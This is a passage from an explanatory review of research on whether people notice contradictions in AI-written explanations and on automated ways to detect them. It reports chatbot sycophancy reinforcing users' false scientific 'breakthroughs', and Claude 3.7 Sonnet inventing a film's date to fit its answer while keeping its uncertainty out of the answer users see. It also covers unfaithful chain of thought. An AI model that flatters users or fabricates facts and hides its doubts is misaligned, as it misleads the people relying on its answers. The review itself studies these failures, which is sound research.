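Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. They also rated the contradictory explanations slightly lower as justifications, at 5.1 out of 7 versus 5.6. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses contradicted themselves. One worked out that the Brazilian share was closer to 50% than to two thirds.

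The contradictions therefore seem to have helped some people, but in about 108 of 155 cases the participant still accepted the wrong answer. The texts were short and required no special knowledge, and the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the conflict. The experiment measured agreement and did not ask people to find contradictions, so some participants may have noticed the conflict and trusted the answer anyway.

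The size of the benefit is uncertain because the contradictory and consistent explanations were for different questions, and people may have found those three wrong answers less believable to begin with. A fairer test would compare consistent and contradictory explanations of the same wrong answer. Agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation averaged 73%, so a contradictory explanation was only three or four points better than none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

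Each of these explanations also contained the right answer. Someone who reads that skin is 64% water and lungs are 83% learns that lungs contain more, even if she doesn't think about contradictions. Participants might have benefited less from a contradiction that did not reveal which side was true, such as two incompatible causes for the same event. Because no explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, the experiment cannot show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

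Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect inconsistencies and highlight them for readers. They warn that an inconsistency may have little or no effect if the response is long or complex, or if the reader needs specialist knowledge to see it.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments for both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation with one another and with an answer alone. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

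Each of 125 participants saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. A good judgement earned 25 cents. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw the reasoning trace, which is DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought.
- One saw a summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display.
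- One saw an explanation of why the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards.
- One saw arguments that the answer was correct and arguments that it was incorrect, also written afterwards.

The researchers define false trust as the percentage of wrong answers among the answers a group judged correct. Because half the answers were wrong, people who guessed would average 50%. The last column also gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate.

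| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 54 | 47.3 (38.2 to 56.5) |
| Reasoning trace | 75 | 54 | 41.9 (33.7 to 50.5) |
| Summary of trace | 66 | 51 | 43.6 (34.9 to 52.6) |
| Explanation in favour | 74 | 58 | 43.9 (35.8 to 52.5) |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 40.9 (32.2 to 50.3) |

Each confidence interval contains all five estimates. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they were calculated as if one person's eight judgements came from eight people. The study therefore does not establish which kind of explanation produces the least false trust.

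The paper also contradicts itself about its main result. Its introduction claims reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in its results the group that saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning traces made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which looks like a modest benefit.

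The evidence for showing arguments on both sides is somewhat better. The group shown both sides was the only one that accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation. In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with both sides (p = 0.017). The odds of judging an answer correctly were 28% lower with the answer alone than with both sides (p = 0.032). These results need repeating with more people because they were the only two below 0.05 among 12 comparisons of judgements.

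Readers given arguments for and against an answer know that the two sets conflict, but readers of a single smooth explanation have to look for a conflict themselves. The study did not test whether anyone noticed contradictions. The arguments against an answer can also be weak. In the paper's example, the answer to an integral is correct, and the arguments against it mostly list mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

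Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes to 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 57% of the reasoning traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations after seeing only the problem and the answer, so it could not report how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly a description of how it got its answer. Readers seem to judge an explanation's faithfulness partly by how clear it is.

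### How much is due to fluency?

Kim and colleagues name fluency as one of the superficial cues that readers rely on when they lack expertise or don't make an effort. But neither they nor Palod and colleagues varied how easily the text read while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from their studies how much fluency itself adds to readers' trust. Adding an explanation to an answer also adds length, facts and an appearance of effort, any of which could make people trust the answer.

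The 1982 experiment suggests that readers can miss contradictions even in text that isn't very fluent. Its text about politics is hard to read, with phrases such as "candidate discriminability", and more than half the students who read the longest versions missed contradictions presented as new information. Easier prose may make the problem worse.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A longer explanation also contains more pairs of statements that might conflict, which can make contradictions harder to find.

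An explanation's tone also affects how much people trust the answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' usual explanations led people to overestimate how often the answers were right. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own level of confidence reduced the overestimate. Other researchers have inserted expressions of doubt into answers or highlighted the uncertain parts. According to Kim and colleagues, only some of these methods help people rely on answers appropriately.

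Readers' prior knowledge may matter more than the style of the explanation. Before showing each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve the problem. Of the answers participants accepted, 21% to 33% were wrong when they had said they knew the answer immediately, depending on the group, compared with 44% to 54% when they had said they could not solve the problem. That gap is much larger than the differences between the five kinds of response, but part of it may arise because people knew the answers to the easier problems, which probably had fewer convincing wrong answers.

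Expertise doesn't necessarily make readers better judges of their own understanding. In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, students who had taken varying amounts of physics or music theory read 16 texts from both subjects. They judged how well they could check inferences based on the texts' central principles, then took a test of such inferences. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less closely their confidence matched their test results. They may have based their confidence more on their general knowledge of the subject than on whether they had understood the particular texts. Jee, Wiley and Griffin's *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (2006) re-examined this finding, which had served for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices. The finding concerns confidence, not the ability to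 find contradictions, so an expert may still notice contradictory ideas in a physics explanation that a novice would miss.

Researchers could measure the effect of fluency by writing a contradictory explanation in two versions, one easy to read and one awkward, with the same claims, length and level of confidence. They would ask some readers to find the contradiction, and give other readers consistent versions to see how often people report contradictions that aren't there. The result is hard to predict, because awkward prose might make readers slow down and check, or it might take up the attention they need for checking.

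### Supposed breakthroughs

In these experiments, participants had little reason to care whether an explanation was right, beyond a small payment or course credit. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes develop a theory with a chatbot over many conversations and want it to be true. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), the LessWrong user eggsyntax describes a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made an important scientific discovery with a model's help, and urges readers in that position to test their ideas before trusting them.

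Theories that people develop with chatbots often combine loosely related ideas from several fields. A person might connect quantum entanglement with consciousness and information theory because all three involve "connection" or "information", although the words mean different things in each field. The chatbot can write a fluent sentence for each link. If the person already believes she has found something important, Otero and Kintsch's account predicts that she will forget or reinterpret whatever conflicts with it. A sycophantic chatbot would make this worse by praising the theory instead of questioning it.

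The post is a warning based on its author's experience. It does not estimate how many people are affected or test whether their theories contradict themselves. Some of the theories may be coherent but false, and others may be too vague to contradict anything.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a much larger study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe forms of this risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That rate covers many kinds of harm, so it is not an estimate of how often people come to believe in false breakthroughs. The conversations also can't show what users believed a week later, or whether someone talked them out of a theory.

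## Testing a text by comparing its claims

A person who suspects that a chatbot has helped her build a false theory can start by listing the explanation's claims and checking whether they can all be true together. This test needs only the text, and it makes her look back at earlier claims. In the reading experiments, people tended to add each new sentence to what they had read without looking back.

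### From a text to pairs of claims

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns and with any date, place or condition that the surrounding text supplies.
3. Compare every pair of claims, using an NLI model or a language model.
4. Give the suspected conflicts to a person, along with the original sentences.

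For the *Prison Break* answer, the second step produces the claims "season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017" and "season 5 of *Prison Break* was released on 30 May 2017". An NLI model might label this pair neutral because the verbs differ. A person has to decide whether the two claims refer to the same event.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A correct explanation of the satellite's orbit may give a different net force for each reference frame. If the rewritten claims leave out the frames, the checker will report a contradiction that the explanation does not contain.

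*LegalWiz* (2025) describes a version of this procedure for synthetic legal documents. A filter selects sentence pairs worth comparing, and an NLI model labels each pair with a confidence score. If the label is "contradictory" or the score is 0.7 or lower, a language model also judges the pair. Human annotators agreed with one another on about 95% of the labels, so people can usually judge consistently whether two such sentences conflict. That figure doesn't measure how many contradictions the filter discards before labeling.

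### Eight false alarms

A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so 40 claims give 780 pairs. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it will raise about eight false alarms. If the text contains one real contradiction and the checker finds it, a person then has about nine pairs to read, which takes a few minutes. With 100 claims, there are 4,950 pairs and about 50 false alarms, which is much more work.

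A person still needs to review the flagged pairs before a text is called incoherent. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, a coherent text with 780 pairs has a 0.99⁷⁸⁰ chance, or about 0.04%, of producing no false alarm, so nearly every such text would fail without that review.

*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) compares methods that check statements in pairs with methods that check a whole set at once. The pairwise methods tended to call sets inconsistent. On two datasets, GPT-4o scored 0.57 and 0.49 when it checked pairs, and 0.93 and 0.71 when it judged each set as a whole. A perfect score is 1, and calling every set inconsistent earns 0.42.

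### Claims that conflict only together

Comparing pairs of claims can also miss a contradiction. One of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment stated that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, and its explanation mentioned that echidnas do not. These two claims conflict only if echidnas are mammals. In general, "all A are B", "x is A" and "x is not B" can't all be true, but any two of them can.

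| Pair | How both can be true |
|---|---|
| All A are B; x is A | x is also B |
| All A are B; x is not B | x is not A |
| x is A; x is not B | Some A are not B |

The three claims cannot all be true. A checker with background knowledge of echidnas may flag the first and last claims even without the second, because it can supply the second from that knowledge. It can't do that when the text is about an unfamiliar chemical or a fictional company.

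*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) reports an experiment with a similar set of claims: the Earth is flat, the Earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT rated the consistency of each pair. It gave lower ratings to "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth is flat", and in one case GPT-4 rated this pair 5, explaining that the claims formed "a possible but not certain logical chain". These two claims are consistent with each other, so the low rating was an error, even though the three claims can't all be true. The paper treats the rating as a sign that the hidden inconsistency among the three can be detected.

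Checking claims in groups of three instead of pairs would catch the echidna conflict, but some conflicts involve more than three claims. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use an argument about colouring graphs to prove that a set of claims can be inconsistent even though every pair in it is consistent. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev each work one of three shifts, and a text claims, for each of the six pairs of people, that the two work different shifts. Any five of these claims can be true together, because the two people in the sixth can share a shift, but all six can't be true, because there are four people and only three shifts. Even someone who knew there were three shifts would have to compare all six claims at once to find the conflict.

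Nobody can check every group. Forty claims form 9,880 groups of three and more than a trillion groups of all sizes.

### Narrowing down a conflict

QXR, a method from He and colleagues, starts by asking a language model whether the whole list of claims is consistent. If the model answers no, an older algorithm called QuickXplain searches for the conflict. It splits the list in half and asks the model about each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must include claims from each, so the algorithm keeps one half fixed while it shortens the other, then does the reverse. It stops at a group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. If the model's answers are reliable, finding a three-claim conflict among 40 claims takes a few dozen questions at most.

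QXR then deletes as few claims as it can to resolve the conflicts it has found, and checks again. The researchers compared this with asking a model to return the largest consistent part of the list in one step. In one test, they planted two to six contradictions in each list of about 28 claims. In one step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed nearly all the contradictions but kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 96% with QXR.

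Claude Opus 4.6 did even worse in one step on these lists, keeping 57% of the valid claims. Excessive caution can't fully explain this, because only 65% of the claims it kept were valid, compared with about 86% if it had kept every claim. On a second dataset, the same model kept 98% of the valid claims in one step and did slightly better without QXR. The planted contradictions in the first dataset were all between two claims, so its results are weak evidence about conflicts among three or more.

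Deleting claims until the rest agree may remove the correct one or hide a genuine disagreement between sources, as He and colleagues warn.

### Assumptions the text leaves out

These methods can only compare claims that are on the list. The incoherent satellite explanation, for example, uses Newton's second law without stating it. Once someone adds "the net force equals mass times acceleration in the frame described" to the claims that the net force is zero and that the satellite is accelerating, the list contains three claims that cannot all be true.

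A reader can find unstated claims by checking words such as "so", "because" and "therefore". At each one, the reader asks what else must be true for the step to work and adds the answer to the list. In the text that warns about correlation and then recommends a diet because people who follow it live longer, the recommendation depends on the claim that their longer lives show that the diet works. An NLI model can compare that claim with the warning.

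A reader can also list assumptions that the text doesn't need. "Cassie hates coffee" and "she buys coffee every day" conflict if people buy coffee only for themselves, but neither sentence depends on that assumption. An assumption belongs on the list only if the explanation fails without it. Deciding whether it does takes judgement and, for a text such as Hsu's physics paper, whose flaw three models missed, specialist knowledge.

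### A second sentence for the same place

Even when a text doesn't contradict itself, researchers can have the model write part of it again and check whether the two versions contradict each other. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) developed an early systematic method for this in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They had each of four models write three short encyclopedia-style descriptions of each of 30 subjects, 360 in total.

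One description, of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, gave his date of birth as 15 August 1955. A small program reduced that sentence to a subject ("he"), a relation ("was born") and an object (the date). The researchers then gave the model the start of the description with the subject and relation, and asked it for a sentence that supplied the missing object. This time the model wrote that he was born in 1960. Leaving out only the object keeps the new sentence on the same topic but lets the model give a different fact.

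A language model then read both sentences in context, explained whether they contradicted each other, and answered yes or no. To measure how common contradictions were, the researchers used human labels instead of the model's answers. Two people labelled each pair independently, then discussed any differences.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction (%) | Contradictions that online text could not settle (%) |
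|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| ChatGPT | 17.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0 | 30.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9 | 20.5 |

The figure of 17.7% measures how often ChatGPT contradicts itself across two answers. A reader sees only the first version of each sentence, so the description may still be coherent. Mündler and colleagues note that their method does not compare sentences from different places in a text.

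The last column shows why the method can be useful for checking facts. When two sentences contradict each other, at least one is false, and a checker can establish this without looking anything up. The annotators could not have resolved about a third of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search. But a contradiction doesn't show which sentence is false, and sometimes both are. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences about him were false. Both sentences were also false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

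The researchers also tested how well four models could detect and remove contradictions in ChatGPT's text. Precision is the share of flagged contradictions that were real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the model flagged.

| Model that checked the text | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Contradictions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 83.2 | 89.5 |
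| Llama 2 70B | 95.3 | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 |

To repair a sentence, the model removed the disputed detail and kept the rest, so the description of Freeman was reduced to the fact that he was born in the United States. After three rounds, the program deleted any sentence that still produced a contradiction. These steps make the text safer but do not find the right date. Detection used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the description and cost four cents at 2023 prices.

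On short factual questions, giving ChatGPT retrieved passages reduced the share of its answers that the method flagged for contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7%. About five in six of these flags were correct.

Models can also learn to detect contradictions from examples. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small models could tell consistent conversations from ones in which a speaker contradicts themselves, for instance by saying they can't eat spicy food and later that they eat it every day. Llama 3 8B got 49.9% right, mainly because it called almost everything contradictory, and 96.9% after further training. But ChatGPT had written the contradictory conversations, while the consistent ones came from two older public collections, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

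### Newer models and longer texts

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 test on the leading 2026 models. More recent studies mostly look for contradictions between distant parts of a single long text, usually a story. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and checked them with o4-mini. The checker picks out passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of every contradiction it reports.

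The reported rates were 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for the older GPT-4o. Most contradictions concerned factual details or the order of events. When a story contradicted itself about a date or time, the two passages were separated by an average of 30% of the story's length, so a checker that compared only neighbouring paragraphs would miss many of these conflicts.

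To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions. The checker found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists found 171, but they were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so careful readers might do much better.

The checker's precision of 88% implies that it also reported about 72 conflicts that nobody had planted, or one for every three stories. For GPT-5, it reported one conflict for every 11 stories. At a rate that low, most of the reported conflicts could be false alarms, although counting the contradictions it missed would raise the true figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can't tell a mistake from a deliberate contradiction. They give the example of a hospital patient whose file and identity card show different names, which the writer of a crime story might have intended.

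The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of writer. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a revised version of the same test and counted 6.2 types of contradiction per 10,000 words when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a story in one go. Li and colleagues had reported 0.54 for an earlier DeepSeek model. The newer model is unlikely to be 11 times worse, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies prompted and judged the models.

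Wan and Chen also found that judges miss more contradictions as a text gets longer. When a judge read whole stories by an early version of their writing system, the reported rate of contradictions fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. The rate fell because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the writing had improved. They then had the judge read everything but report a contradiction only if its second half appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words. Someone checking a long report could do the same, one chapter at a time.

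### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

Asking a model whether a whole text is coherent would be quicker than comparing its claims. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 pairs for research on human readers, and the researchers added seven with help from Claude. The two stories in a pair are identical except for one passage. In one pair, for example, Mary is a strict vegetarian in the first story, while nothing in the second rules out her eating meat. She later orders a cheeseburger in both.

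The researchers first trained linear probes on the internal activations of six open models to detect which version of a story the model was processing. They applied the probes at the end of the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Probe correct at the critical sentence (%) | Probe correct at the end (%) | Rating, coherent version | Rating, incoherent version |
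|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 67 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 82 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 68 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 82 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84 | 63 | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85 | 60 | 6.17 | 5.97 |

At the critical sentence, the probe did far better than chance (50%) for every model, but by the end of the story it was often not much better than chance for the smaller ones. Most of the ratings barely separated the two versions. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not help. In the study's published version, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) add that the separation inside the models also weakens when the difference between the stories is subtler.

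One explanation is that the models detect the conflict and then lose that information. Llama 3.1 70B fits this explanation, since it was among the best on the probe at the end and gave the most clearly separated ratings. But a model may still be able to retrieve the information from the critical sentence even if it is not copied to the last word. As a related test, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) proposes that future work search models' reasoning traces for contradictions that they detect but leave out of their answers.

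The probe may also have detected surprise instead of incoherence, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. The critical sentence was less predictable to all six models in the incoherent version, where, for example, a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, but a good plot twist in a coherent story is also unpredictable. The researchers also trained the probe on labelled stories and specified which sentence it should examine, advantages that an ordinary user lacks.

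The models' high ratings are not clearly wrong. "Mary is a vegetarian" and "Mary ordered a cheeseburger" can both be true, since she might have given in to temptation or ordered for a friend. A story containing both sentences is incoherent only if one assumes that Mary acts in character and that the writer would have mentioned a reason if she didn't. A person might also give a story 6 out of 7 if only one sentence seemed odd. The study measured people's reading times, so it doesn't show how they would have rated the stories.

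The reasoning models made another mistake. When asked whether a text contains inconsistencies, a model may report one that isn't there. For example, Qwen3 8B, checking a story, called it "a bit odd" that a character exercised before and after his walks.

The models responded more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. The researchers suggest that general knowledge is enough to detect the first kind of conflict, whereas the second depends on a detail given only in the story, such as Mary being a vegetarian. They report no such difference in people, who read both kinds of critical sentence in about the same time. But that comparison combines the coherent and incoherent versions, so it doesn't show how much each kind of conflict slowed people down.

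All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, but the results still favour asking about particular claims over asking for an overall grade. A reader can check two quoted sentences herself, whereas a grade of 6 gives her no indication of where to look.

### Models that check their own answers

Many automated systems have a model review its own work before anyone else sees it. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this relies on the model applying its concepts the same way when it writes and when it checks.

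Song and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could perform such a check on its own answers. They asked it related questions separately, such as whether carbon dioxide increases the number of polar bears and whether carbon dioxide decreases it, and grouped the answers into sets. Only 51.1% of the sets were consistent. They then showed GPT-4o each set and asked whether it was consistent. GPT-4o identified 39.2% of the inconsistent sets and wrongly labelled about a fifth of the consistent ones as inconsistent. Its overall accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 51.1% for labelling every set consistent. A much smaller model trained by the team to judge whole sets identified 54.8% of the inconsistent ones.

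ChatGPT had done much better than GPT-4o on a different task in 2023, when it detected 83% of the contradictions in its own descriptions. Mündler and colleagues gave it two sentences about the same fact and asked it to explain its reasoning before deciding whether they contradicted each other, whereas GPT-4o had to work out which of several answers were related.

Models trained to reason before answering are better at noticing contradictions between statements. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models received contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places. They could either work out the relation between two places or point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. Because every case was contradictory,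 these figures don't show how often the models would wrongly object to consistent statements.

### Fifteen memos among 700

The hardest of these tests combines a long document with contradictions that appear only when at least three statements are compared. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives models 700 memos containing 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects. Exactly 15 memos conflict with the rest. In one example, one memo schedules the teacher of Algebra 101 for Friday at 2 p.m., another names Ms Lee as that teacher, and a third schedules her for Monday at 9 a.m. An answer is correct only if it lists all 15 memos and no others.

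Comparing every pair of statements would take about 3.1 million comparisons and would still miss these conflicts. Comparing every group of three would take 2.6 billion. Pham and colleagues suggest reading the memos once, entering every statement in a table of relationships, and using the table to check what follows when two facts are combined.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact set in 44% of attempts when it read all the memos in its prompt. The researchers also let it work with the memos through different harnesses, which are programs that give a model tools and manage what it reads. With mini-swe-agent, which lets the model search files and run its own code, it succeeded every time, at about half the cost of reading all the memos directly. With OpenCode, which also provides files and a command line, it succeeded in 10% of attempts. With a third harness, RLM, it succeeded in 92% of attempts, but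 at 12 times the cost of mini-swe-agent.

The memos suit this approach because each statement can be entered in a table as a person, a course and a time. A moral argument or an explanation of a p-value is harder to put in a table because someone first has to decide what its sentences mean and which assumptions they need.

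## Testing an explanation against what it implies

A tester who finds no contradiction in an explanation can still check it by asking the model another question whose answer the explanation implies. If a model writes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the tester can start a new conversation and ask which season Australia has in July. If the explanation were right, Australia would have summer then, as Europe does. A model that answers "winter" has contradicted its explanation, although each answer is coherent on its own.

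A tester can also use the further question to check what influenced the model, for example by repeating the pupil's question about the seasons with the other opinion in it. This tests faithfulness, whereas the question about Australia tests self-consistency. Some published tests involve both properties, so a failure can be explained in more than one way.

### Searching for the opposite explanation

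In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searches for inputs on which a model contradicts its own explanation. They tried it on a small neural network for NLI that read a premise and a hypothesis and wrote a one-sentence explanation of how the two were related. A separate network then chose "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" from the explanation alone.

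The search works as follows:

1. Train another network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that would produce that explanation.
2. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or switching to another sentence pattern. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the backwards network, which returns a new hypothesis.
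4. Give the model the old premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether it writes one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that a guy is outside in the snow, the model explained that snowboarding is done outside, but when it was just "The guy is outside", the model explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

From 9,824 test items, the program found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of them and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82%, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or a success rate of about 4.5%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see a contradiction. The program accepted only exact matches, so it missed every paraphrase. However, the researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

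The method measures self-consistency across answers, but Camburu and colleagues explain why this doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Suppose a model answers that a photograph contains an animal "because there is a dog in the image", then answers that it doesn't contain a husky "because there is no dog in the image". The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the model recognises dogs.

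A tester can run a similar search on a chatbot. If the chatbot explains that a satellite stays up because the forces on it balance, the tester writes down the opposite, that the forces don't balance, and thinks of a question likely to produce that answer, such as why the satellite's path curves.

### Asking a question both ways round

A tester doesn't need to search for an implication to test when a question has an obvious opposite. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The questions compared the dates, sizes and locations of fairly obscure films, people and places. They asked each of 16 models every question ten times, with instructions to reason step by step before answering yes or no.

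One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The researchers put each question to Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model answered no 198 times, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning gives "yes" to the opposite question, but Gemini answered no to that 126 times, and many of its responses included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation reads well alone, but the second rules out the comparison of latitudes across continents that the first relies on.

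The researchers flagged a pair only if three conditions held. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to favour either yes or no across all questions of that type. And the favoured answer had to be wrong for the question it did worse on. A model that guessed would answer each question correctly about half the time, so it would rarely meet the first condition.

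The table gives the share of pairs flagged for 11 of the models. The last two columns show how often the model changed its facts or its line of argument within the flagged pairs. A pair can show both changes or neither.

| Model | Flagged pairs (%) | Changed facts (%) | Changed argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 51 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 67 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | 76 | 28 |
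| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | 99 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 36 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 | 88 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | 68 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | 100 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04 | 100 | 0 |

The lowest rates are based on very few cases, seven pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short thinking. Some of these cases could also be due to ambiguous questions. One of the researchers checked a sample of the pairs that passed their filter and judged 2% ambiguous, which is higher than the rate for most of the better models. In one flagged pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and also that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida. Published figures for Mérida's area range from 27 to 59 square kilometres, depending on the boundary used.

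Answering no to both questions is a contradiction, so the test measures self-consistency directly. Arcuschin and colleagues also take it as evidence of unfaithfulness, because the order of the two names affected Gemini's answer and its reasoning never mentioned the order. But the husky problem also applies here. A different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, and each chain of thought may then report the facts the model recalled.

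Arcuschin and colleagues give two reasons to think faulty recall isn't the whole explanation. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed a change of argument with no change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. They also fitted linear probes to Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far the model leaned towards yes on different types of question. That suggests the lean precedes the reasoning, although the researchers picked this probe from many layers and positions. Faulty recall remains possible for the many pairs where only the facts changed. The researchers call their measure "behavioural faithfulness" and stress that a model can pass the test and still reason in a way its text doesn't report.

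In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, plainly invented facts. It said in all 25 runs that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 runs that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and changed the other film's date to fit its answer. When the researchers asked only for *Puratchikkaaran*'s date, the model gave years from 1987 to 2013 or, without extended thinking, said it had no information. It expressed uncertainty in 32% of its thinking traces but never in the answer a user would see.

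### The same reasons for opposite answers

Models can also give the same reasons for different answers. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight model configurations a document containing a false claim. Under one prompt, the model saw the document after answering from memory, and under another, it was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim under one of these prompts and rejected it under the other.

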